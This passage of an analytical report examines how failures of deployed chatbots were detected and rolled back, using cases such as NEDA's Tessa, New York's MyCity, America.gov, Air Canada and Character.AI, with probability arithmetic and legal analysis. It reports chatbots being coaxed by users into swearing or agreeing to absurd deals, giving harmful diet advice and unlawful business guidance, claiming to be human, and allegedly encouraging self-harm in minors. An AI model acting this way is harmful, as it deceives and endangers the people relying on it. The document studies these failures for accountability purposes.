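| DPD | 18 January 2024, by the company's account | 18 or 19 January | 18 or 19 January | 0 to 1 day | 0 to 1 day |
| Ask Jamie | Unknown | By 4 October 2021 | 4 October 2021 | Unknown | Unknown, probably short |
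| Cursor | April 2025 | By 17 April 2025 | No withdrawal reported | Probably days | None |

The dates given for DPD are based on the assumption that the company made its statement on 19 January, the date of the incident entry in OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024). These dates apply only to the chatbot's swearing.

### When the customer provokes the failure

Operators often object that the customer was trying to make the chatbot fail. Thompson told HuffPost that somebody had attacked Tessa (*The National Eating Disorders Association Disabled Its Chatbot*, 2023), and Cass reported a 600% surge in traffic with signs of "bad actors trying to trick Tessa". If a user has to work hard to get a bad answer, that answer may be weak evidence of what ordinary customers receive.

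The objection partly applies to PMX AI, a chatbot version of Malaysia's prime minister. It launched on WhatsApp on 18 July 2026 and went offline the next evening. Users got it to write program code and, when they limited its answers to yes or no, to advise against voting for him again. But Wong (2026), in *PMX AI goes offline a day after launch*, found that it generally explained government policy fairly accurately and made no factual errors on simple questions. The operator expected to restore it on 20 July. An earlier government chatbot, MyGOV AI, went offline in 2025 after users found that it gave inaccurate and nonsensical answers, and was still suspended almost a year later.

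The objection is much weaker for Tessa. Maxwell opened with an ordinary question about support, and Tessa was the first to bring up healthy eating. Conason pushed harder. She wrote that she had an eating disorder and that her therapist had advised against losing weight, then asked how many calories to cut. She told The Daily Dot that many of her own clients struggle with these kinds of questions. Jamie Drago, who worked for an eating-disorder treatment company and got similar advice from Tessa, was shocked that nobody at NEDA had thought to block diet questions.

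NEDA believed that Tessa could send only prepared answers, but a single generated answer was enough to disprove this, even if it came from a hostile test. Rauws thanked the people who had tested the chatbot out of concern.

Beauchamp, by contrast, asked DPD's chatbot for insults and got them. The swearing harmed only DPD, but it showed that customers could persuade the chatbot to do things the company would never have approved, and those might include more than insults. The BBC noted that a car dealership's chatbot had agreed a month earlier to sell a Chevrolet for one dollar.

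### How many conversations it takes

Some simple arithmetic shows how long an operator might wait for a first report. Suppose that a share *p* of conversations go wrong and that a share *r* of the affected customers report it. Each conversation then has a probability *pr* of producing a report and 1 − *pr* of producing none. If conversations are independent of each other, the chance that *n* of them produce no report at all is (1 − *pr*)^*n*. Therefore:

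Chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *pr*)^*n*

If, for example, 0.5% of conversations go wrong and 3% of affected customers report it, *pr* is 0.00015, or one report per 6,667 conversations on average. The chance of at least one report is about 14% after 1,000 conversations and about 95% after 20,000.

A small charity might need years to reach the 20,000 conversations that a large company might have in a day. Thompson told The Daily Dot that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa before the reports in May 2023, and soon afterwards told VentureBeat that the total was 5,289 (*Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*). If each person had one conversation, the illustrative rates would give a 31% to 55% chance of at least one report in more than a year of service.

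The formula also implies that the number of customers who get a wrong answer before somebody reports one depends only on *r*. When *r* is 3%, the first report comes after an average of 33 wrong answers. Halving the error's frequency would double the wait for a report, but just as many customers would get a wrong answer in the meantime. The chance of a report reaches 95% after about 100 customers have received a wrong answer.

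Real conversations are not independent, because a faulty update can raise *p* overnight, as DPD said happened to its chatbot, and one popular post brings in more people who know what to look for. NEDA's Thompson told VentureBeat that Tessa had gone off-message in 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, or about 25 times. At a reporting rate of 3%, the chance of at least one report would be only 53%. But several people published bad answers within about a day, probably because many had come to test the chatbot and some were professionals in the field. The number of bad answers before these testers arrived is unknown, and Gizmodo relayed Maxwell's point that outsiders couldn't tell how many of the first 2,500 users had received harmful advice.

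### Errors that customers don't recognise

The reporting rate *r* is the share of affected customers who recognise the error multiplied by the share of those who then report it. Nearly everyone recognises the error in an absurd answer. If a wrong answer is so plausible that only 1% of affected customers recognise the error, and 3% of those report it, *r* falls from 3% to 0.03%. The chance of at least one report after 20,000 conversations is then about 3% instead of 95%, and reaching 95% takes about two million conversations, of which 10,000 go wrong. If no customer recognises the error, the chance stays at zero however many conversations there are.

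Customers can expose insults and nonsense within hours, as in viral drive-thru videos, while a believable mistake about a price or a rule may go unreported for months. Customers who have already relied on a wrong answer might still report the consequences, as Cursor's users did, or discover the mistake when the operator refuses to honour the answer, as an Air Canada passenger did.

On 12 February 2026, a customer of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths wrote on Reddit that its assistant, Olive, had asked for a date of birth and then started talking about its mother, who it said was born in the same year (Roche, 2026, *Woolworths “Angry Mother” AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses*). A user on X added that Olive had claimed to be a real person and recalled its mother's angry voice. Woolworths had removed the lines by 27 February, according to RNZ's *Australian supermarket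 giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026). Olive stayed in service, so this was closer to a repair than a rollback.

Woolworths said that an employee had written the lines several years earlier and that many customers had liked Olive's personality, according to Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats*. Some callers may have heard the same script for years and found it odd or charming, but not worth posting about.

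Olive also got the prices of basic items wrong. Further testing revealed those errors after the stories about Olive's "mother" had drawn attention, according to the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026). A wrong price matters far more to a household on a tight budget than a remark about a birthday, but shoppers have to know the right price to notice the error.

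The advice Maxwell received was also hard to recognise as harmful. She said it "might sound benign to the general listener", since many people expect advice about losing weight to recommend a moderate calorie deficit. Seeing the danger required knowing what such advice does to a person with an eating disorder. The visitors most at risk may have been the least likely to report the advice, because it matched what the disorder already led them to believe.

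An operator that reads its own transcripts doesn't have to wait for a customer to recognise an error. The original Tessa team read more than 150,000 lines, counting both sides of the conversation, in at most 60 hours. At that speed, one person could read 25,000 messages in about ten hours. A reader who knew NEDA's policies would probably have spotted the calorie targets. To spot a wrong supermarket price, a reader would also need the price list.

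## Journalists who tested government advice bots

Press tests of government chatbots are good at finding believable mistakes about rules, the kind that customers seldom report, because reporters can read the law first. A shop owner who asks a chatbot whether the shop may refuse cash usually hasn't read the law, and so has no reason to doubt a wrong answer.

### How a press test works

A useful test starts with a question that an ordinary user might ask and that has a settled legal answer. The reporter compares the bot's reply with the statute, often with help from a specialist, and asks the agency for comment before publishing. The agency may learn of the error from that request.

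Several people should ask the same question, because a language model can answer it differently each time. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one time in ten, one test has a 10% chance of exposing the error, and ten tests have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10). Repetition also helps show whether a wrong answer was a fluke. A chatbot that is wrong half the time would give ten people in a row a wrong answer only about once in a thousand attempts (0.5^10). Both calculations assume that the replies are independent, so they don't hold if the service stores a reply and gives it to everyone who asks the same question.

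### New York's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot for people starting or running a business. It was part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's digital services under Mayor Eric Adams, and ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services. The city said the chatbot would offer "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages".

The Markup, a non-profit newsroom that investigates technology, tested the chatbot about five months later. It published the results on 29 March 2024 together with two local newsrooms, THE CITY and Documented. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* lists these errors, among others:

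| Question | Chatbot's answer | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
| May a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a 2020 city law |
| May an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Are there rules on telling staff about schedule changes? | No | Yes |
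| May a funeral business conceal its prices? | Yes | No, under federal rules |
| May a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | No, if the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Is there any limit on residential rents? | No | Yes, for the city's many rent-stabilised homes |

Rosalind Black, citywide housing director at Legal Services NYC, found the last two errors when she tried the chatbot after hearing about the test. The Markup found similar errors in other languages and later reported that the chatbot couldn't correctly state the minimum wage.

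The voucher question shows why it matters to ask a chatbot the same question more than once. The chatbot had at some point correctly told one reporter that landlords must accept vouchers, but when ten members of staff asked, all ten got the wrong answer. Unless their replies were linked, the chatbot was probably wrong well over half the time on this question. The result doesn't measure its accuracy on other questions, because the reporters chose subjects where a mistake would matter.

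The city's spokesperson, Leslie Brown, replied that the chatbot was a pilot and had "already provided thousands of people with timely, accurate answers". That could be true despite the errors. In an interview with The Markup, republished by the journalism site Nieman Lab, Columbia University data journalism professor Jonathan Soma said his impression was that the chatbot was "almost never right", but neither he nor Brown gave a count of right and wrong answers.

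Soma also built a small retrieval-augmented chatbot, similar to the city's, that correctly answered some of the landlord questions the city's chatbot had got wrong. He suspected that the city's documents had never been loaded properly. An outside tester can show that an answer is wrong but can only guess at the cause.

As with the hotel robots, people who dealt with the service noticed its errors before the press reported them. Andrew Rigie, who runs the NYC Hospitality Alliance, a group representing restaurants and bars, told The Markup that a business owner had already alerted him to inaccuracies and that he had seen some himself.

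It is not known whether the business owner or Rigie had told the city. The chatbot's page invited users to report inaccuracies through a feedback form, and the city said it would review questions to improve the answers. The city Comptroller later examined this process in an audit. If the errors dated from the launch and the city learned of them through The Markup, the detection delay was five to six months.

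Senior officials don't seem to have known earlier. THE CITY (2024) obtained a recording of a panel that March at which Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, said the chatbot had "garnered trust". He mentioned Air Canada, whose chatbot had misinformed a customer about refunds, and said, "That can't happen to government." He probably wouldn't have chosen that example if he had known what his department's chatbot was telling landlords.

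### Fixes, disclaimers and more wrong answers

On 2 April 2024, Adams acknowledged the problems at a press conference and said the chatbot would stay online. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, he said he had given the story to his team so they could fix the problems. He argued that technology improves by letting users find problems, and that only fearful people would abandon it at the first sign of trouble.

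Adams had a point, since real users ask things no test team thinks of. But users can report only the errors they recognise. A landlord who turned away a tenant on the chatbot's advice might learn of the mistake only from a complaint or a fine, and the tenant might never learn the reason.

The city also changed the warnings on the page. It had earlier warned that the chatbot might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". In the new text, it called the chatbot a beta product and told users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. Users who followed the disclaimer would also have to look up the rules themselves, which the chatbot was supposed to make unnecessary.

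Other people soon ran their own tests. Patrick Tyrrell, a lawyer who represents tenants, asked the chatbot whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if their landlord didn't make repairs, and posted its flat "no". The Markup asked the identical question twice and got two replies that differed drastically from Tyrrell's. One included a disclaimer that the chatbot was "not a lawyer", which the reporters had not seen before. The city may have been changing the system while the reporters were testing it.

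*New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) describes a test by the Associated Press on 3 April, five days after the original story. The chatbot wrongly suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, not disclosing a pregnancy or refusing to cut their dreadlocks. It also answered that a restaurant could serve cheese bitten by a rat after assessing the damage and informing customers. The business magazine Entrepreneur also tried the chatbot and found several inaccuracies.

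These later tests were useful because most of the Associated Press's questions covered subjects that The Markup's story hadn't. An operator can correct every answer that a newspaper prints and leave the rest of the system unchanged, so testers need new questions to find out whether the operator fixed anything else.

The city improved some answers and also appears to have limited which questions the chatbot would answer. According to the introduction to the Soma interview, published within a year of the test, the chatbot seemed to answer fewer questions. If the city restricted it on purpose, it narrowed the service long before the full withdrawal, probably because of the press test. By January 2026 visitors also had to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it, though disclaimers alone don't amount to a rollback.

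### Why a new mayor shut it down

In late January 2026 Mayor Zohran Mamdani, Adams's successor, held a press conference about a $12 billion gap in the city's budget. Reporters pressed him on what he might cut, and he named the chatbot. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. By 4 February, 677 days after The Markup published its test, the city had taken the chatbot down and posted on its page that the "beta test has ended".

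The link between the reporting and the withdrawal is unusually well documented. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, the mayor's spokesperson, Dora Pekec, said that a member of Mamdani's transition team had seen the stories by The Markup and THE CITY and had suggested the chatbot to him as a possible saving. This calls for some caution because The Markup was reporting on its own influence, but the statement came from a named official who had no obvious reason to flatter the newsroom.

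The stated purpose of the cut was to save money, but that explains little by itself. Half a million dollars is about 0.004% of the $12 billion gap, and Mamdani admitted that it wouldn't be enough to close it. The actual saving may have been even smaller. The Markup couldn't establish what the chatbot cost to maintain, and building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. If Mamdani's figure referred to that work, most of the money had already been spent.

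Inaccuracy doesn't fully explain the withdrawal either. Adams's administration had known about the wrong answers for about 21 months and kept the service. The chatbot's reputation probably made it easy to cut once a new mayor needed examples of waste, particularly ones he could blame on his predecessor. An accurate chatbot at the same price would have been a much weaker example.

It is also unclear whether Mamdani called the chatbot "unusable" because its answers were wrong or because, after it was narrowed, it answered too little to be useful. The Markup's account of his decision cites no tests newer than its own from 2024, so the evidence for withdrawing the chatbot may have been almost two years old.

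### California's wildfire chatbot

The Markup, by then part of the Californian newsroom CalMatters, later tested a chatbot from Cal Fire, the state's fire protection agency. The agency had launched the tool by 9 May 2025 to provide fire prevention resources and "near-real-time emergency information", according to *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025), from the governor's office. Citibot, a South Carolina company, built the chatbot, which drew its answers from two of the agency's websites.

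The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025) appeared two months after that announcement. The reporters compared the chatbot's replies with official information and reworded their questions to see whether the answers changed. When they asked what to put in an "evacuation kit", the chatbot listed specific items. When they asked about a "go bag", a "wildfire ready kit" or a "fire preparedness kit", it either sent them to a website or added that it wasn't sure what they should have. Two of those three terms appeared on the website the chatbot was using.

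The chatbot also gave outdated information. It described a fire in San Bernardino County as 50% contained, citing an update from 10 June, although containment had reached 85% by 16 June. It couldn't provide evacuation orders. When asked who issues them, it sometimes correctly named law enforcement and sometimes replied that it didn't know.

The Markup wrote that the chatbot answered none of its queries incorrectly. But when the reporters asked about jobs at the agency, the chatbot said there were none, while the state's own site listed two. The reporters apparently classed this as out-of-date information, though someone looking for work would probably call it wrong. The chatbot also gave an old figure for the fire, but it included the figure's date, so a careful reader could have noticed.

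Issac Sanchez, the agency's deputy chief of communications, agreed that people could reasonably expect the chatbot to handle questions about evacuations. Before launch, he and a team of about four had tested it by entering questions they thought the public would ask. A group that small can easily miss how frightened people would word their questions, but the missing evacuation information should have been easier to catch.

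Sanchez said that the agency was reading users' questions and improving the answers, so it may have known of some faults before the reporters called. The reporters saw one improvement themselves. When they asked the chatbot what it could help with, it had no answer in early May but described its subjects by mid-June. The story reported this repair but no rollback. Sanchez asked the public to "be patient", and the agency planned to keep the chatbot until at least 2027.

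### America.gov and the loss of correct answers

The chatbot answers that drew attention to America.gov were accurate. The Trump administration launched the site on 29 September 2026 with a chatbot to help people find federal information and services. The chatbot runs on the language models Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, and the White House promised answers "only from official government sources".

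On launch day, reporters asked the America.gov chatbot about subjects on which President Trump disputes the official record. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) describes the replies the Associated Press received. The chatbot said that federal sources showed no widespread fraud that had changed the 2020 election result, that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and that recent warming comes largely from human greenhouse-gas emissions.

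The chatbot's replies began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch event. When asked about the election again, it said it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same response when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies, both matters of public record.

The next day's tests gave mixed results. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (2026), Lotz described asking the chatbot at about 9:15 a.m. who won that election and getting a refusal. An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, but a colleague in Arkansas got the correct answer, that Joe Biden won. For a colleague in Florida, the response sometimes depended on the wording of the question. By the time the article came out that afternoon, Lotz was getting factual answers again.

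Other outlets' findings from that day are hard to reconcile. Daniel Dale, CNN's fact-checker, said the chatbot would no longer answer whether Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history, a claim it had correctly denied the day before, according to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026). But The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP story, reported that the chatbot still rejected the claim that inflation under Biden had been the "worst" ever. The two questions were worded slightly differently, and the time of day may also have mattered.

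Fortune ran the Associated Press story under a headline stating that the White House had made the chatbot stop answering, but the story reported only that the chatbot's replies had changed. AFP wrote that it was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings. The White House said that the site would "continue to be updated", and the agency that Lotz asked about the chatbot's restrictions did not immediately respond.

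David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. A question might be so close to the model's limit for "too political" that chance decides the outcome. Gemini and Grok might treat it differently, or the site might return a stored reply, since it keeps some answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could be responsible but said the restrictions might also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wanted.

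The first refusals seem more likely to have come from a deliberate change than from chance, because several newsrooms saw the chatbot refuse questions it had answered shortly before. A deliberate change explains the return of factual answers less well, unless somebody reversed it. If officials did restrict the chatbot, they narrowed the service, at least for some users and for about a day, but if the replies varied by chance, there was no rollback.

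Publicity gives an operator a reason to remove answers that embarrass it, even correct ones. Democratic politicians had been sharing the chatbot's election answers, which presumably displeased the White House. Refusing a whole subject is also quicker than making every answer on it reliable. When New York narrowed what its chatbot would answer, it may have removed correct answers along with wrong ones, but no one has published a count.

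Whether America.gov failed depends on its purpose. If it was meant to give answers from official sources, as promised, it worked on the first day and failed when it later refused to answer. But an agency could reasonably want a chatbot for federal services to stay out of election disputes, in which case the first-day answers were the mistake. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford University, told The Markup in the Cal Fire story that agencies should set performance criteria before they choose a supplier, and that ideally an independent body would write the benchmarks. Such criteria would have let outsiders judge whether the refusals corrected a fault or created one.

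In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder, a physician and epidemiologist, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects for CBS News and found both right and wrong answers. The chatbot's health answers cite agencies under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. If an agency's page were wrong, a chatbot could repeat it accurately and still mislead a patient, so a medical reporter has to check the answer against the research as well as the page.

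### Who gets tested, and how often

Newsrooms tested America.gov within hours because the president had launched it and its answers contradicted him. No one published a test of the Cal Fire chatbot for two months, or of New York's for five, and the same newsroom did both tests. Press attention follows news value, which is a poor guide to risk. A bad answer about an evacuation could endanger someone's life, while most people already know who won the 2020 election. Many smaller agencies' chatbots may never be tested.

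A test also goes out of date quickly. America.gov's replies changed between morning and late afternoon, and Tyrrell's rent question got different answers within days. A newsroom could ask a fixed set of questions every week and record when the answers changed, but that takes staff time and rarely produces a second story.

Operators don't have to act on press reports. Adams kept the New York chatbot after national coverage, and Cal Fire kept its own while working on repairs. Future services may also be harder to test from outside. The next version of America.gov, due in early 2027, is meant to let people complete applications, such as those for Medicare enrollment. Any reporter can ask a public chatbot about Medicare rules, but would need an applicant's help to check what it did with that person's application.

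## Courts and tribunals

An operator can decline to answer a reporter's questions, but it will probably lose a legal claim if it doesn't respond to the customer's account of what went wrong. The claim may also end in a public ruling. Most failures never reach a court or tribunal, because a wrong answer alone is not enough to support a claim.

### What a claim needs

A claimant must usually have lost something. A shopper who gets a wrong price from a supermarket's assistant may lose a dollar, and a customer who sees a chatbot swear loses nothing. Other losses are large but hard to trace to the chatbot, such as those of a tenant whose landlord follows its bad advice.

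The claimant also needs a record of what the system said, and callers to a voice assistant rarely have one. The operator may have a transcript or recording, but a court can normally order the operator to hand it over only after the customer has started a claim.

Then somebody has to think the claim worth the trouble. In British Columbia, Jake Moffatt paid C$125 in fees to claim C$880 from Air Canada at the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. The tribunal generally orders the loser to repay the winner's fees, so Moffatt stood to gain C$880 or lose C$125. Leaving aside the hours of work, such a claim pays on average if:

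Chance of winning > fee ÷ (fee + loss)

Moffatt needed about a 12% chance of winning for the claim to be worth the tribunal fee. At the same fee, a customer who had lost C$50 would need a 71% chance. Small losses can therefore go unclaimed even if a chatbot causes thousands of them, unless the customers can sue as a group.

Finally, the claim needs a legal ground, since a wrong answer is not unlawful in itself. In the United States, companies have argued that free-speech law protects what their chatbots produce. Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, contended that its users have a First Amendment right to receive information from generative AI (MLex, *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights*, 2025). OpenAI made a similar argument in November 2026, comparing conversations with AI to books and video games, when it asked a judge to dismiss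 lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). If courts accepted this argument broadly, they would dismiss many claims before examining the facts.

A legal claim can bring out evidence that customers and reporters can't obtain. A court can order the operator to produce documents and can hear its employees under oath before deciding whose account to believe. A small-claims tribunal that works from written submissions, however, may learn very little about the system itself.

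### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's published reasons in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) set out the dispute. Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued.

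The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page on the same website with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider requests made after travel. Moffatt also called the airline, and an employee estimated the reduced fare at about C$380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee said anything about applying after travel. Moffatt then bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for C$845.38.

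| Date | Event | Days since the chat |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November 2022 | Chatbot gives the wrong rule | 0 |
| 17 November 2022 | Moffatt first applies for the reduced fare | 6 |
| 5 February 2023 | Moffatt emails the airline a screenshot of the chat | 86 |
| 8 February 2023 | Airline admits the chatbot used "misleading words" | 89 |
| 14 February 2024 | Tribunal issues its decision | 460 |

Moffatt learned of the error from the airline's employees, who explained that the airline did not accept late applications. The airline knew of the error by 8 February 2023, and possibly from 17 November 2022, if Moffatt's first application that day mentioned the chatbot. It therefore found out between 6 and 89 days after Moffatt's chat. Nobody has established when the chatbot started giving this answer, so the full detection delay is unknown.

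The tribunal did not detect the failure, because Air Canada had admitted it more than a year before the ruling. The remaining dispute was over who should pay for it. Moffatt's screenshot seems to have mattered a great deal, because after weeks of correspondence, Air Canada admitted the failure three days after Moffatt emailed the image. Without the screenshot, the tribunal would have had to weigh a customer's memory against a webpage that stated the rule correctly.

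The airline offered Moffatt a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt refused. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called it "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity theory was Rivers's interpretation of an argument that the airline had not explained, though news coverage often presents it as the airline's own words.

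Moffatt had no lawyer and had not named a legal ground. Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts:

- The business owed the customer a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- The customer reasonably relied on the statement.
- The customer lost money as a result.

Rivers found that Air Canada owed its passenger a duty of care because of their commercial relationship, and that it was negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The webpage showed that the chatbot's answer was wrong. Rivers also found that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it appears on a fixed page or comes from a chatbot.

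The closest question was whether Moffatt should have followed the link to the correct rule. Rivers said the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website over another, or why they should have to check one against the other. Air Canada's argument still has some force, since the rule was one click away. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price, which Moffatt's questions about the discount beforehand and persistence afterwards supported.

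Air Canada relied on its tariff, the contract governing its fares, but that defence failed because the airline did not supply the relevant part. It also gave no figure for the bereavement fare. Rivers drew an adverse inference, the assumption that a party withheld evidence because it would not have helped, and accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380.

He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The damages appear to be C$20 too low because of two addition errors. The decision gives the total for the two tickets as C$1,630.36 instead of C$1,640.36, and it makes the reduced outbound fare C$10 too high.

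### What happened to the chatbot

The public record does not show whether or when Air Canada corrected or withdrew the chatbot. In its email of 8 February 2023, the airline said it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the decision doesn't record any update. Two days after the ruling, Belanger found no chatbot on the airline's website (*Air Canada must honor refund policy invented by airline's chatbot*). The airline didn't respond when asked whether it had removed the chatbot. It said only that it would comply with the ruling and considered the matter closed.

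The chatbot could have disappeared because of the ruling, but it could also have disappeared months earlier or been offline for a day. If Air Canada withdrew it in the two days after the ruling, the withdrawal delay was about a year. The tribunal did not order a withdrawal. It can order a party to stop doing something in some cases, but Moffatt asked for money.

The case also revealed almost nothing about why the chatbot was wrong, because Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how it worked. A spokesperson later said that the airline had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available, according to *Proving AI's misrepresentations* in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine. So the best-known ruling on a chatbot's false answer probably concerned an outdated or badly written script. The tribunal also didn't need to know how many other grieving passengers had received the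 same advice, because Moffatt's claim didn't depend on them.

### Character.AI and the deaths of minors

Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, including imitations of real people, is the clearest case of lawsuits preceding a chatbot's rollback. It fits the definition of an AI service only loosely, because it is closer to a companion than to a replacement for staff.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, according to Dawn. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, alleging that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot modelled on *Game of Thrones*. The same day, Character.AI introduced changes to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The company could hardly have designed these changes in a day, so it probably knew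 of the problem before the lawsuit.

In later lawsuits, two Texas families alleged that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm and suggested that killing one's parents could be a reasonable response to limits on screen time, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025). Journalists also found problems. In 2024 the BBC found chatbots impersonating two dead British teenagers. In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found one based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which kept flirting with a reporter who had said she was a child.

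On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, after first limiting them to two hours a day. This only narrowed the service, because adults kept the full service and teenagers could still create videos and stories with the characters. The change took effect about 13 months after Garcia sued and 21 months after her son's death.

The company gave reasons other than the lawsuits. Its announcement, which Movieguide quotes, cited "recent news reports raising questions" and questions from regulators. But the lawsuits may have contributed by prompting regulators to act. Several US states began investigating after Garcia's suit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), which summarises a court filing by state attorneys general. Press reports seem to have had a separate, narrower effect, as the company removed several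 of the individual chatbots that the Bureau had identified.

Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, said he had not seen a company "take responsibility in this manner" in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. If he is right, lawsuits rarely produce such a change before a judgment. Meetali Jain, another lawyer for families suing Character.AI, told Nolan that the company had neither explained how it would verify ages nor dealt with the design features that make people, including adults, dependent on the chatbots.

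In January 2026 the company, its founders and co-defendant Google agreed to settle Garcia's lawsuit and four others, ABC 17 News reported. The court documents did not disclose the terms, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). Because of the settlements, no court in these cases decided what the chatbots had done or whether they contributed to a child's death, though settling can spare a family years of litigation and a painful trial. The C$880 dispute, by contrast, produced nine pages of public findings about a chatbot.

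State authorities can reveal some of what a settlement leaves hidden. Kentucky sued the company the day after the settlement filings. According to Bot Mutiny, the state's complaint cites company records showing more than 2.1 million US accounts with a declared age under 18 by March 2025. Reporters could not have found that number by testing the chatbots from outside.

Because no court ordered the restriction on minors, the company remained free to lift it. CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* that the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and sought a buyer, and that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that the restriction covered only users whom the company had correctly identified as minors, and that a buyer could lift it at any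 time.

### SyRI and Robodebt

In two older cases about government benefits, courts played a larger part in ending an automated system. Neither involved a chatbot, and the first falls outside the definition of an AI service.

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch program that combined personal data from several government bodies to flag people for investigation for possible benefit or tax fraud. The Dutch data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, had criticised the plans by 2014. Civil-society groups, later joined by the trade union federation FNV, went to court in 2018. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

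This claim succeeded without an individual who could show a wrong result. People whom SyRI flagged did not automatically learn of it, so an ordinary damages claim like Moffatt's would have been very hard to bring. The groups challenged the rules instead. The state would not disclose the risk model, so the court held that it could not verify how the system worked. As with Air Canada's missing tariff, withholding evidence weakened the operator's case. The court ruled against the state because the safeguards were inadequate, but it did not establish how often SyRI flagged the wrong people.

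Robodebt was the nickname of an Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts automatically from 2016. It often spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, although benefits depended on income in each fortnight. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, averaging would assign A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights. The person would then appear to have failed to report income while out of work.

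Many people had pointed out the problem before a court ruled on it. A royal commission later found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with social security law. Recipients began to publicise false debts around the end of 2016, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the scheme in April 2017. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Decisions at that level were not public, and the government did not appeal to a more visible body. The scheme continued for more than two and a half years after his ruling.

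Victoria Legal Aid brought a test case in the Federal Court for Deanna Amato, a welfare recipient with a disputed debt. The case drew public attention to whether the government could lawfully raise debts from averaged income alone. On 19 November 2019, the government announced that it would stop doing so. Eight days later, the court declared Amato's debt unlawful, with the government's consent. Commonwealth Bank also conceded its workplace dispute before the tribunal ruled. A pending case can change an operator's decision because the operator's lawyers have to assess whether they can win.

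A later class action over Robodebt ended in a settlement without an admission of liability. Much of what the public knows about the officials' decisions comes from the royal commission, which could compel witnesses and reported in 2023. If the 2014 warning reached people with the power to stop the scheme, the operator knew of the problem before the scheme began, and there was no detection delay.

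### Confidential outcomes and wider influence

A court acts only when somebody brings a case, unlike a regulator with a duty to monitor, and operators can often keep cases from reaching a public ruling. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, asked in National Magazine whether Air Canada would have been better off settling with Moffatt, and noted that it may have tried. C$880 would have been a small price for avoiding worldwide coverage. Small claims that end in a public ruling may therefore disproportionately involve operators that misjudged the publicity or customers who refused to settle.

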